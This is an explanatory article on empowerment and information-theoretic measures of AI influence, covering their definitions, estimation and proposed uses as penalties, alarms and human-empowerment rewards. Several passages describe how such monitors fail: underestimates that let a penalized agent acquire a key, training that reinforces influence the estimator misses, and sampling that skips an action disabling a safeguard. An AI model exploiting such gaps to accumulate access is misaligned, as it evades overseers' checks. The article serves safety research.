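# Estimating Empowerment and Information-Theoretic Impact Measures for AI Safety

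## Mutual information, empowerment and their proposed uses in AI safety

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over its own future. It reflects roughly how many distinguishable outcomes the agent could bring about by acting, and how reliably. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial creatures with no particular task. Some AI safety researchers have since proposed subtracting it from an AI system's reward, so that the system avoids positions of great influence. Others have proposed monitoring it for signs that a system is gaining access nobody intended, and others have proposed rewarding an AI for keeping the empowerment of the people around it high.

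Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two reasons for wanting a numerical measure of power. The first is that optimal agents tend to acquire power whatever their objective, so recognising an AI that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. The second is that people can lose control gradually, through many small transfers of power that each look harmless, and noticing this requires tracking how much power they still have.

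### The information-theoretic quantities

One coin is enough to illustrate all the definitions. The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has zero. Entropy is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

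The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of p from q is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If p is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.531 bits. Swapping them gives 0.737 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

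Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a device watches a fair coin and prints each result. If it never errs, the mutual information between the coin and the printout is 1 bit. If it prints the wrong face 10% of the time, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.531 bits. The drop is this large because a reader of the printout cannot tell which results are wrong. Mutual information falls to zero at a 50% error rate, then rises back to 1 bit at 100%, since a copy that is always reversed is as informative as a correct one. Mutual information therefore measures how much Y depends on X, regardless of whether the dependence is the one anybody wanted.

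There is a second way to write the same quantity, as an average KL divergence:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x)\,D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Before anyone sees the coin, the noisy copy is equally likely to show either face. Seeing the coin shifts those odds to 90–10, a change of 0.531 bits whichever way the coin fell. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's influence in the same form, replacing the coin with the agent's choice among several ways of behaving and the copy with the state the agent later reaches. The more each choice shifts the odds over future states, the more influence the agent has.

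An agent's influence depends on where it is, which calls for conditional mutual information. This is the mutual information within each situation z, averaged over situations:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,I(X;Y\mid Z=z)$$

Suppose the copying device works perfectly, except that on half of all days, chosen at random, it reverses every result. The coin and its copy then share no information for someone who doesn't know which kind of day it is, but 1 bit for someone who does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, similarly show that a calculation can miss an agent's control if it lumps together states in which the same action has different effects. Conditioning can also remove a false appearance of influence. People open umbrellas shortly before rain, so umbrellas and rain share a good deal of information, but they share almost none given the state of the clouds. Song, Gore and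 Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore score an agent by $I(a_t; s_*\mid s_t)$, the information its present action carries about a later state, given the present state.

The last definition is channel capacity, the largest mutual information obtainable over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The copying device with 10% errors has a capacity of 0.531 bits, which it reaches when the input is a fair coin. With the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.211 bits, and with the two-headed coin it is zero. Capacity depends only on the device, while mutual information also depends on the input. For agents, the corresponding distinction is between potential empowerment, which is what an agent could control, and effective empowerment, which is what it does control under its policy.

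### A motive without a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for one scoring rule that might serve any creature, so that people who build adaptive systems would not have to write a new rule for every machine and every task. They argued that many behaviours share a striving towards situations in which one could do many different things if one wanted to. Good Othello players, for example, try to keep many moves available, and money and social rank are useful to people and chimpanzees partly because of what they allow their holders to do.

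To turn this into a number they treated the agent's body as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions into the world, and its own sensor receives whatever comes back n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\, S_{t+n})$$

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without randomness, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and distinguish.

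Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 61 cells in five, which gives 2.32 and 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. Close to the box, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now determine the box's final position as well as its own. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor, the value fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box exactly as before. Empowerment leaves out any influence over things outside the measured variables, which is harmless in a grid world but matters much more when someone relies on the number for safety.

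Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for doing something because it is satisfying in itself. In machine learning, the term means a reward that the agent computes from its own situation, with no external task. An agent driven by empowerment scores the states it could move to next by their empowerment and moves to the one with the highest score. It does not have to use the options available there.

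*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a widely read list of research problems, illustrates this with two agents. One is locked in a small room and has low empowerment. The other has a key, and its empowerment is higher because it could get outside within a few steps and affect the world there. To use invented figures, if the first agent can bring about 8 distinguishable states and the second 64, their empowerments are 3 and 6 bits, even if the second agent never touches the lock. The difference also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the effect is measured. If reaching and unlocking the door takes four steps, a calculation with a two-step horizon gives both agents the same empowerment.

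For years, experiments with agents that maximize empowerment were mostly limited to mazes, pole-balancing problems and other small simulations. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested them in Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, with no external reward. The agents' internal reward counted only control over their inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn skills for lowering it. The agents gathered resources, made and used tools, and built houses at night, when enemies appear. If an AI system working in a company accumulated tools and access in the same way, beyond what its assignment required, safety researchers would call this power-seeking.

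### What a penalty, an alarm and a reward demand of the number

Amodei and colleagues proposed turning the sign around. They were concerned with side effects, changes to the environment that the task did not require, and they wanted something stricter than an agent that refrains from causing them. A cleaning robot, in their example, should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. So they suggested subtracting empowerment from the reward:

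$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda\,\mathfrak{E}$$

where λ sets the price of a bit. They added at once that the plain version would not quite work, since a single button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for at most one bit.

Even with a better definition of influence, a penalty can fail if the estimate of influence is too low. In the example of the room and the key, suppose the agent earns 10 points by working inside the room and 11 by fetching the key first, and the penalty is half a point per bit. Staying, at 3 bits, is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and fetching the key, at 6 bits, is worth 11 − 3 = 8, so the agent stays. If the estimate for the agent with the key is 4.5 bits instead of 6, fetching the key appears to be worth 8.75, and the agent fetches it. If both estimates were 1.5 bits too low, the agent would still stay, but a hard limit of 5 bits in place of the per-bit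 penalty would let it fetch the key. A penalty therefore needs an estimate that does not understate influence, ideally an upper bound. The methods that scale best tend to give lower bounds instead. For example, the method that Ji, Lin and colleagues use aims at a lower bound on empowerment, which is reasonable for an agent seeking high empowerment but unsuitable for a penalty.

The estimate must also stay accurate when an agent is trained on a reward that includes it. An estimator can be accurate on nearly everything an agent ordinarily does and still miss some rare kind of influence. If the estimate is used as a penalty, training reinforces any behaviour that raises the task reward and whose influence the estimator misses. Accuracy on data collected before the penalty was added is therefore weak evidence of accuracy afterwards.

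An empowerment estimate can be less accurate when it is used as an alarm, provided that nobody trains the agent against it. Song and colleagues tested this use on language model agents operating a shopping site's administration pages. They removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. Logging in gives access to far more of the site, so it should stand out in the estimates. Across 182 runs, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The true value can never be negative, so the second figure must be wrong. This need not matter for an alarm, which must first rank actions that open up more of the world above those that do not.

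An alarm based on empowerment estimates also needs a threshold, which depends on their absolute values. If the estimates are half a bit higher on one website than on another, or shift when the estimator is retrained, a threshold chosen in one setting may trigger constantly or never in the other. For an agent that takes 10,000 ordinary actions a day, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of them produces a hundred false alarms to review each day. Even a correct alarm doesn't establish power-seeking. The agents in this test had to log in to do their assigned work, so the score detected a gain in access, and deciding whether that gain was excessive required a separate judgement about what the task needed.

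The third use is based on a human's empowerment rather than the robot's own. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) developed an idea that Salge and others had sketched in 2014, in which the robot chooses its actions to maximize a human's empowerment. They hoped to get some of the protection that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws promise without teaching a machine what "harm" means. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and low when the robot is close enough to get in the person's way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference.

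Because the robot picks the option with the highest score, only differences between options affect what it does. Suppose a person really has 3.0 bits of control if the robot steps out of a doorway and 2.6 if it stays. An estimator that adds 2 bits to both scores still makes the robot step aside. An estimator that is exact for staying but half a bit too low for stepping aside gives 2.6 and 2.5, so the robot stays. Average error over many states, which a developer would naturally check first, can therefore favour the wrong estimator. In flat regions, where the true difference is zero, any noise in the estimate decides what the robot does. If the robot learns by training on the score, optimization again becomes a problem, but the dangerous errors are now the ones that overstate how much control the person has.

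Even a developer who computes one of these measures exactly may be relying on the wrong one for the person it is meant to help. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection to whether people can attain their goals. A reversed copy of a coin flip carries as much information as a faithful copy. In the same way, a control panel on which every button produces somebody else's intended result carries as much information as one that works. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with two goal-based measures in randomly generated environments, the scores were correlated, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

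## Deciding exactly what to measure

Two developers can correctly measure the empowerment of the same agent in the same state and get 2 bits and 0 bits, if they make different choices about what counts as an action, what counts as an outcome and whose behaviour to assume. They need to settle these choices before collecting data, because more data cannot reconcile estimates of different quantities.

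### What an agent could do and what it does

Take an agent in the middle of an empty grid that can step north, south, east or west, and that always steps north. Its potential empowerment over one step is

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

The maximum comes from choosing each direction a quarter of the time, which gives 2 bits. Its effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximization, calculated under the agent's own policy π:

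$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

The agent always steps north, so its next cell is certain and the value is 0 bits. Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010) distinguishes the information an agent could send into the world from the information it actually sends. Ji and colleagues call these quantities potential and effective empowerment.

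The potential value is always at least as large as the effective value, because the maximum covers the agent's own policy. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the effective value as a lower bound on the potential one. The bound can be very loose. An agent that steps north 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time has an effective empowerment of only 0.24 bits. A low effective value is therefore no evidence that an agent lacks access to something, or even that it leaves that access unused. An agent that takes over the same server on every run scores zero because there is no uncertainty about the outcome.

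An effective value can only be positive if something varies. Ji and colleagues vary a "skill", a label that selects one of several ways of behaving. Suppose the grid agent is told at random to go in one of four directions and always obeys. The instruction and the final cell then share 2 bits of information, even though anyone who knows the instruction can predict the agent's behavior perfectly. Anyone who reports an effective value should therefore say whether the action, the skill or the task varied.

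Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, with every trail down still available. One who seeks effective empowerment walks down, taking different trails on different occasions. A penalty on effective empowerment would not affect the hiker who waits at the summit. Potential empowerment is the relevant quantity for the robot that carries a bucket of water among sensitive electronics with no plan to use it.

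Assuming that the agent picks uniformly among its actions avoids the maximization, but it can understate the agent's empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its potential empowerment is 1 bit, but under a uniform choice the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If the hundredth action disables a safeguard, the uniform calculation gives very little weight to the agent's ability to do so.

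Potential empowerment depends on other agents' policies, but not on the agent's own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a person's empowerment by averaging the robot's behaviour into the dynamics of the world. A person has 1 bit of control over a door if a robot opens it exactly when they knock, but none if the robot opens it at random. A person's empowerment is therefore always relative to some assumption about what the robot will do.

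### Fixed plans and reactions

In the original definition, the agent picks a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without adjusting to what it observes. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, each action can depend on what the agent has seen so far.

Empowerment can be zero when the agent must fix its plan in advance (open-loop) but positive when it can react to what it observes (closed-loop). Suppose that two buttons turn a lamp on and off, but a coin flip determines which button does which, and the agent sees the result before it presses. If the agent fixes its plan before the flip, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever button the plan names, so the agent has 0 bits of control. If it reacts to the flip, it can produce either result, which is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most scenarios,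 and the closed-loop version to require much more computation. The difference may be small in a maze with fixed walls, but that is a riskier assumption for a software agent that reads the output of each command before issuing the next.

The agent's control also depends on what it knows at the start. Capdepuy considers an agent at one end of a three-cell corridor that can step left, step right or stay. If it knows which end it is at, it can choose between two cells and has 1 bit of control. If it doesn't know and both ends are equally likely, it has only 0.58 bits. An observer who knows the agent's position when the agent doesn't would therefore credit it with more control than it can use.

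Reactions also create a problem for mutual information itself. Imagine a light that turns red or green at random every second, and an agent that always presses the button matching the colour it has just seen. The buttons are connected to nothing. Over ten rounds, starting from a light the agent has already seen, the presses and the later lights share 9 bits, all because the light affects the agent. Directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990, leaves this part out:

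$$I(A^n \to S^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Here S_t is the state that follows action A_t. Each term counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal. A press that repeats the previous colour reveals nothing more about the next one, so every term is zero. *Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on the subject, gives the general accounting:

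$$I(A^n; S^n) = I(A^n \to S^n) + I(S^{n-1} \to A^n)$$

The last term is the flow from states back to actions, and in the example it makes up all 9 bits. When the agent follows a plan without reacting, this term is zero and directed information equals mutual information. For an agent that reacts, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define potential empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can achieve, including policies that use the whole history.

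### How far ahead to look, and at what

A horizon can be too short, as with the locked room whose key is four steps away, or too long. In a 100-cell maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. With a one-step horizon, only the walls next to the agent affect the value. Salge and colleagues point out that with a 100-step horizon, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so the value is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. A penalty based on that number would subtract the same amount wherever the agent went, so it would not affect the agent's choices.

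A longer horizon can also affect potential and effective empowerment differently. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, choosing uniformly between two actions gives 1 bit over one step but only about 0.2 bits over five, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. Potential empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout because the agent has lost no options, even though random behaviour reflects those options less as the horizon grows.

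A fixed horizon counts an effect at step 10 and ignores one at step 11. Ji and colleagues replace it with a random stopping time, so that the outcome is the state the agent occupies after t steps with probability

$$(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$$

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets the timescale. With γ = 0.99, half the probability falls within the first 69 steps. Discounting removes the sharp cut-off but gives very little weight to effects that come after a long delay. Suppose an agent can choose whether a program will run 500 steps from now, and the measured outcome records the program's effects but not the schedule. That choice adds less than 0.007 bits, however drastic the program's effects are. With a fixed horizon of 501 steps, it would add a full bit.

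The designer must also choose whether to measure control over the final state or the whole path. On the open grid of the previous section, five steps give 5.93 bits if we count final cells and 11.61 bits if we count the 3,125 different paths. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path and allow the agent to react. They note that this version is at least as large as those based on fixed plans or final states. That makes it the cautious choice for a penalty, but many of the additional bits may be trivial. For example, a robot that must clean ten rooms in any order has 21.8 bits of control over the order and none over which rooms end up clean.

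Measuring only the final state has the opposite weakness. An agent that could switch off an alarm for an hour and then switch it back on would have no influence on the alarm's final setting, but a measure used to protect the building should count that hour.

### Outcomes and their resolution

In a deterministic, discrete world, potential empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable states the agent can reach, so the result depends on which variables are measured. A person who can choose among four meals has 2 bits of control over dinner, while a person who can choose among 1,024 screen wallpapers has 10 bits of control over the screen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment passes over an interface that lets the person attain every candidate goal. It picks one that, like the wallpaper menu, gives broad control over details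 that serve no goal the person might have.

Grouping outcomes into bins can produce differences in measured control that do not exist in the world. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2, while the measurement rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it appears to have 1 bit of control. At 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have none.

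Without bins, the value may have no upper limit. If an outcome exactly copies an action that can be any real number, it carries all of that number's digits, and the channel capacity is infinite. Noise makes the capacity finite, provided that the size of the actions has a limit as well. For an outcome that equals the action plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

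where P is the largest variance the actions may have and N is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of that of the actions, the capacity is 3.33 bits. At a hundredth it is 6.64 bits, and at a thousandth 9.97. A real machine has some noise of its own, which a developer can measure. A deterministic simulation has none, so the developer has to choose a level, and with it the answer.

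If the agent has only a finite number of actions or skills, the noiseless value saturates instead of diverging. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, calculate the limit for K equally likely skills and a random stopping time. If no two skills lead through the same state after the start, the mutual information is

$$I = \gamma \log K$$

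With probability 1 − γ, the agent is stopped at the shared starting state, which gives no information about the skill. Otherwise, the state identifies the skill completely. For 16 skills and γ = 0.99, the mutual information between skill and state is 3.96 bits, whether the skills take the agent to points a millimetre apart or to 16 different cities.

Adding noise to outcomes makes an agent's measured control depend on how far apart those outcomes are. Suppose two actions lead to points one metre apart, and the developer adds Gaussian noise to the outcome. The agent has almost exactly 1 bit of control if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, 0.16 bits if it is one metre, and about 0.002 bits if it is ten metres. Jung and colleagues had to add noise for this reason when they tested empowerment on simulated balancing tasks with deterministic physics. In a pendulum task with 125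 possible action sequences, too little noise would have pushed every state's value towards log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, while too much would have made the sequences' outcomes indistinguishable. They report that the right amount depends on the horizon and the length of a simulation step, and that they knew no better way to set these numbers than trial and error.

Where the noise enters also matters. Garg and colleagues add it to the agent's actions. If the same lever moves a load ten times as far in one machine as in another, noise on the lever blurs each load's position in proportion to how far the load moves, so both machines score the same. A fixed amount of noise on the load's position instead gives a higher score to the machine that moves its load farther. Adding noise to the outcome seems closer to what people mean by impact, but it requires someone to decide how large a difference in the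 outcome has to be before it matters.

### Influence and coincidence

An agent receives an instruction to go to the kitchen half of the time and to the study the other half. It hums a different tune for each room, then walks to that room. In a log of its behaviour, the tune predicts the final room perfectly, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But the instruction is a confounder, a common cause that makes the tune and the room correlated even though neither affects the other.

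To find out what the tune does, an experimenter can choose it by flipping a coin, without changing the instruction or the walk. Each of the four combinations of tune and room then occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information between tune and room is zero. If the experimenter randomizes the direction of the walk instead, the coin flip determines which room the agent ends up in, and the mutual information between walk and room is 1 bit. Randomizing works because the coin flip has no connection with the instruction or anything else that could affect the room, so any remaining dependence must come from the action's effect on the outcome.

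Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turned this into a definition. They compare the method to putting dye into a river: the dye has to be something the river does not already contain. Their measure, information flow, is the average KL divergence from the previous section with one change:

$$I(A \to S') = \sum_a p(a)\, D\Big(p(s' \mid do(a))\,\Big\|\,\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s' \mid do(a'))\Big)$$

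The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the action to a from outside, regardless of what the agent would have done. For the tunes, p(room | do(tune)) is 50–50 in both cases, so the flow is zero.

Taking the maximum over ways of choosing the action does not remove the need for intervention. A developer who estimates the probability of each room given each tune from the log, then computes the channel capacity, still gets 1 bit. Salge and colleagues therefore define potential empowerment as a capacity under intervention. They allow observed data as a substitute only when there is no common cause and the outcome has no effect on the action. Directed information does not help with the tunes either, because it corrects for the agent's reactions to recorded states, and the instruction is not one of them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) warns against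 confusing information flow with directed information, since directed information involves no intervention.

Recording the confounder and conditioning on it sometimes helps, as it did with the clouds behind umbrellas and rain. For the humming agent, conditioning on the instruction correctly gives the tune a score of zero. But the walk also scores zero, because an agent that always obeys walks the same way whenever it gets the same instruction. The log has no case where the agent was told to go to the kitchen and walked to the study, so we can't tell from it what would have happened. If the agent chose partly at random, comparing runs with identical inputs would work, since only the random draw would differ between them.

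A longer log does not solve the problem, because different mechanisms can produce identical data. Ay and Polani give an example with two such mechanisms. In a concrete version, an instruction makes two operators press the same one of two keys. One machine always outputs the first operator's key. The other does so when the keys agree and picks at random when they differ. As long as both operators follow the instruction, the two machines behave identically. If an experimenter holds the second key fixed and randomizes the first, the information flow from the first operator to the outcome is 1 bit in the first machine and 0.31 bits in the second.

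*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the flow in the undisturbed system. For example, colleagues who rely on an agent's messages may stop doing so once an experimenter starts sending messages at random. Some actions are also too harmful to randomize, such as a deployed agent deleting a database. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) mentions the alternative of using detailed knowledge of the system's causal links and rules. With a good enough model of the dynamics, a developer can set the actions in the model instead of in the real system.

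## Computing empowerment when the dynamics are known or modelled

A model of the dynamics gives the probability of each outcome for any sequence of actions, which is enough to calculate potential empowerment. In a small environment, the result is as accurate as the model. But the amount of computation grows so quickly with the horizon that calculations for larger systems rely on approximations, and the most efficient of these can miss the kinds of influence that matter most for safety.

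### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

An agent at a closed door can wait, which does nothing, or push, which opens the door half the time. If it pushes with probability q, the door opens with probability q/2, and the mutual information between action and outcome is

$$I(q) = h(q/2) - q$$

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The subtracted q is there because each push leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. A uniform choice, with q = 0.5, gives 0.311 bits. The maximum is 0.322 bits, at q = 0.4. The best mixture favours waiting because its result is certain.

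Trying values of q works for two actions but not for hundreds. The usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts from a uniform distribution over the actions and repeats three steps.

1. Mix the outcomes of all actions according to their current probabilities:

$$p_k(s') = \sum_a p_k(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$$

2. Calculate how far each action's outcomes are from that mixture:

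$$d_k(a) = D\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p_k(s')\big)$$

3. Shift probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the mixture:

$$p_{k+1}(a) = \frac{p_k(a)\,2^{d_k(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p_k(a')\,2^{d_k(a')}}$$

The average of the divergences, weighted by the current probabilities, is the current mutual information. For the door, the calculation runs as follows:

| Updates | Probability of pushing | Divergence for waiting (bits) | Divergence for pushing (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
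|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit the two divergences are equal, so the third step no longer changes anything.

Jung and colleagues stopped the algorithm when an update changed the estimate by less than 0.00001 nats, or after 150 updates. A small change does not guarantee a small error, because a calculation that converges slowly also changes little from one update to the next. A better rule uses the largest divergence in the current row, which is never below the capacity. This is because, for any way of choosing actions, the average divergence from a fixed distribution is at least the mutual information, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The current mutual information is never above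 the capacity, so the two numbers are lower and upper bounds on it. For the door, the bounds are 0.311 and 0.415 bits at the start, and after ten updates they differ by less than 0.001 bits. An influence penalty should use the upper bound, which is safe as long as the model is correct.

Some problems take far fewer updates. In the earlier example of 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state, a single update assigns half of the probability to the remaining action and gives the exact answer, 1 bit.

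### Long horizons and continuous states

For open-loop empowerment, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as one action. With five actions available at each step, there are 125 sequences over three steps and 9,765,625 over ten.

In a deterministic world, a program can compute empowerment by counting reachable states instead of trying every action sequence. On an open grid, those 9,765,625 sequences end in only 221 different cells, so extending a list of reachable cells step by step gives the answer, log₂ 221 ≈ 7.79 bits, almost immediately. Merging sequences with identical outcome probabilities never changes the capacity, but in a random world different sequences often have slightly different outcome probabilities, so there may be little to merge.

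Another way to reduce computation is to run the algorithm on a random sample of sequences. This gives a lower bound on empowerment, since any way of choosing among the sampled sequences is also a way of choosing among all of them. A sample of 1,000 can never give more than 9.97 bits. It can also miss an important sequence. If only one ten-step sequence disables an alarm, the sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. Choosing the sequences carefully helps. Jung and colleagues cite work by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2009), whose pruning of the tree of sequences extended the horizon more than tenfold with similar computation in discrete worlds. In their own experiments, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several simulation steps, which covers more time with fewer decisions but excludes plans that need faster changes.

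In a continuous world, the divergence for each sequence becomes an integral over states. Jung and colleagues replaced it with a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over M outcomes drawn from the model:

$$d(a) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log_2 \frac{p(s'_j\mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s'_j\mid a')}$$

The denominator requires the probability density of every sampled outcome under every sequence, so the number of densities grows with the square of the number of sequences. With the 200 samples per sequence they used, 125 sequences require about 3 million densities. The 9,765,625 sequences of a ten-step horizon would require 1.9 × 10¹⁶, which would take about 150 petabytes to store.

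Short horizons were enough for the balancing tasks tested. In one, a simulated pendulum had a motor too weak to lift it in one movement, and the agent always took the action that led to the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright and kept it there, much as an optimal controller did when given that goal explicitly. The agent also kept a simulated bicycle from falling from a wide range of starting positions. In one case, it recovered from a tip to one side but not from the mirror image of that tip. Both starts were close to the point where a fall becomes unavoidable, and the agent recovered from both when given more samples, so Monte Carlo error alone had caused the fall. With a two-link robot gymnast, the agent reached and held a handstand, but it had to be given a ready-made balancing action because full torque in either direction was too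 coarse for balancing.

Jung and colleagues also dropped the assumption of known dynamics. They modelled observed single-step transitions with Gaussian processes, a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then chained the predictions together. Each prediction starts from the average of the previous one and ignores its uncertainty, so this method tends to understate how uncertain the final state is. This makes outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are, which raises the empowerment estimate. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible over three to five steps.

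One approach encourages exploration by raising the empowerment estimate where the learned model is uncertain, towards its maximum, the logarithm of the number of action sequences. If empowerment were used as a penalty, the same adjustment would be a sensible precaution, because the agent would receive the maximum penalty for entering situations that the model does not cover.

### The linear-Gaussian approximation

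For a system that moves smoothly, a matrix can replace the list of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a fast approximation of this kind for the pendulum, and Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derive it for general dynamics. The derivation starts from the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing. If the agent's actions are small, each one shifts the final state roughly in proportion to its size:

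$$s_{t+n} \approx \bar{s}_{t+n} + F a + \eta$$

Here s̄ is the final state on the path without actions, a is the list of n actions, and η is Gaussian noise. Each entry of the sensitivity matrix F is how far one component of the final state moves per unit of one action. The chain rule gives these entries by multiplying the effect of an action on the next state by the effect of that state on the one after, and so on to the horizon. For ten steps with one motor, F has only ten columns.

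A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then splits F into independent channels. In channel i, a particular pattern of actions moves the final state in a particular direction, with a gain of σ_i. If the noise has a variance of 1, the capacity formula for a single Gaussian channel applies to each, and the total is

$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{P_1+P_2+\dots\,\le\,P}\ \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2 P_i\right)$$

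P limits the total variance, or power, of the actions, and P_i is the share that goes to channel i. The best division is called water-filling:

$$P_i = \max\!\left(0,\; w - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Each channel is like a section of a tank with its floor at height 1/σ_i², so weaker channels have higher floors. An amount P of water fills the tank to a common level w, and the depth of water in each section is the power that channel gets. Sections with floors above w stay dry. With gains of 2 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. If P is 0.5, the stronger channel gets all the power, and the total capacity is 0.79 bits. If P is 1, the level rises to 1.125, the weaker channel gets 0.125 of the power, and the total capacity is 1.17 bits.

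The formula also explains why agents that seek empowerment balance poles. Near the top of a pendulum's swing, gravity amplifies a small push, so the gains are high. With P and the variance of the final noise both equal to 1, empowerment over ten steps is 3.21 bits in a system where every displacement grows by 20% per step and 0.95 bits in one where it shrinks by 20%. Tiomkin and colleagues establish this link between empowerment and sensitivity in general. The size of the advantage depends on where the noise enters, because an unstable system amplifies random disturbances too. If a disturbance with a variance of 1 also arrives at every step, empowerment falls to 0.50 and 0.40 bits, respectively.

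### Learning the linear channel

Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, considered Blahut–Arimoto too computationally demanding for a robot to run while it moves. They passed a Gaussian distribution of actions through a neural network that represented the dynamics and used a closed-form formula to compare the resulting distributions. They demonstrated the method on a pendulum with known equations.

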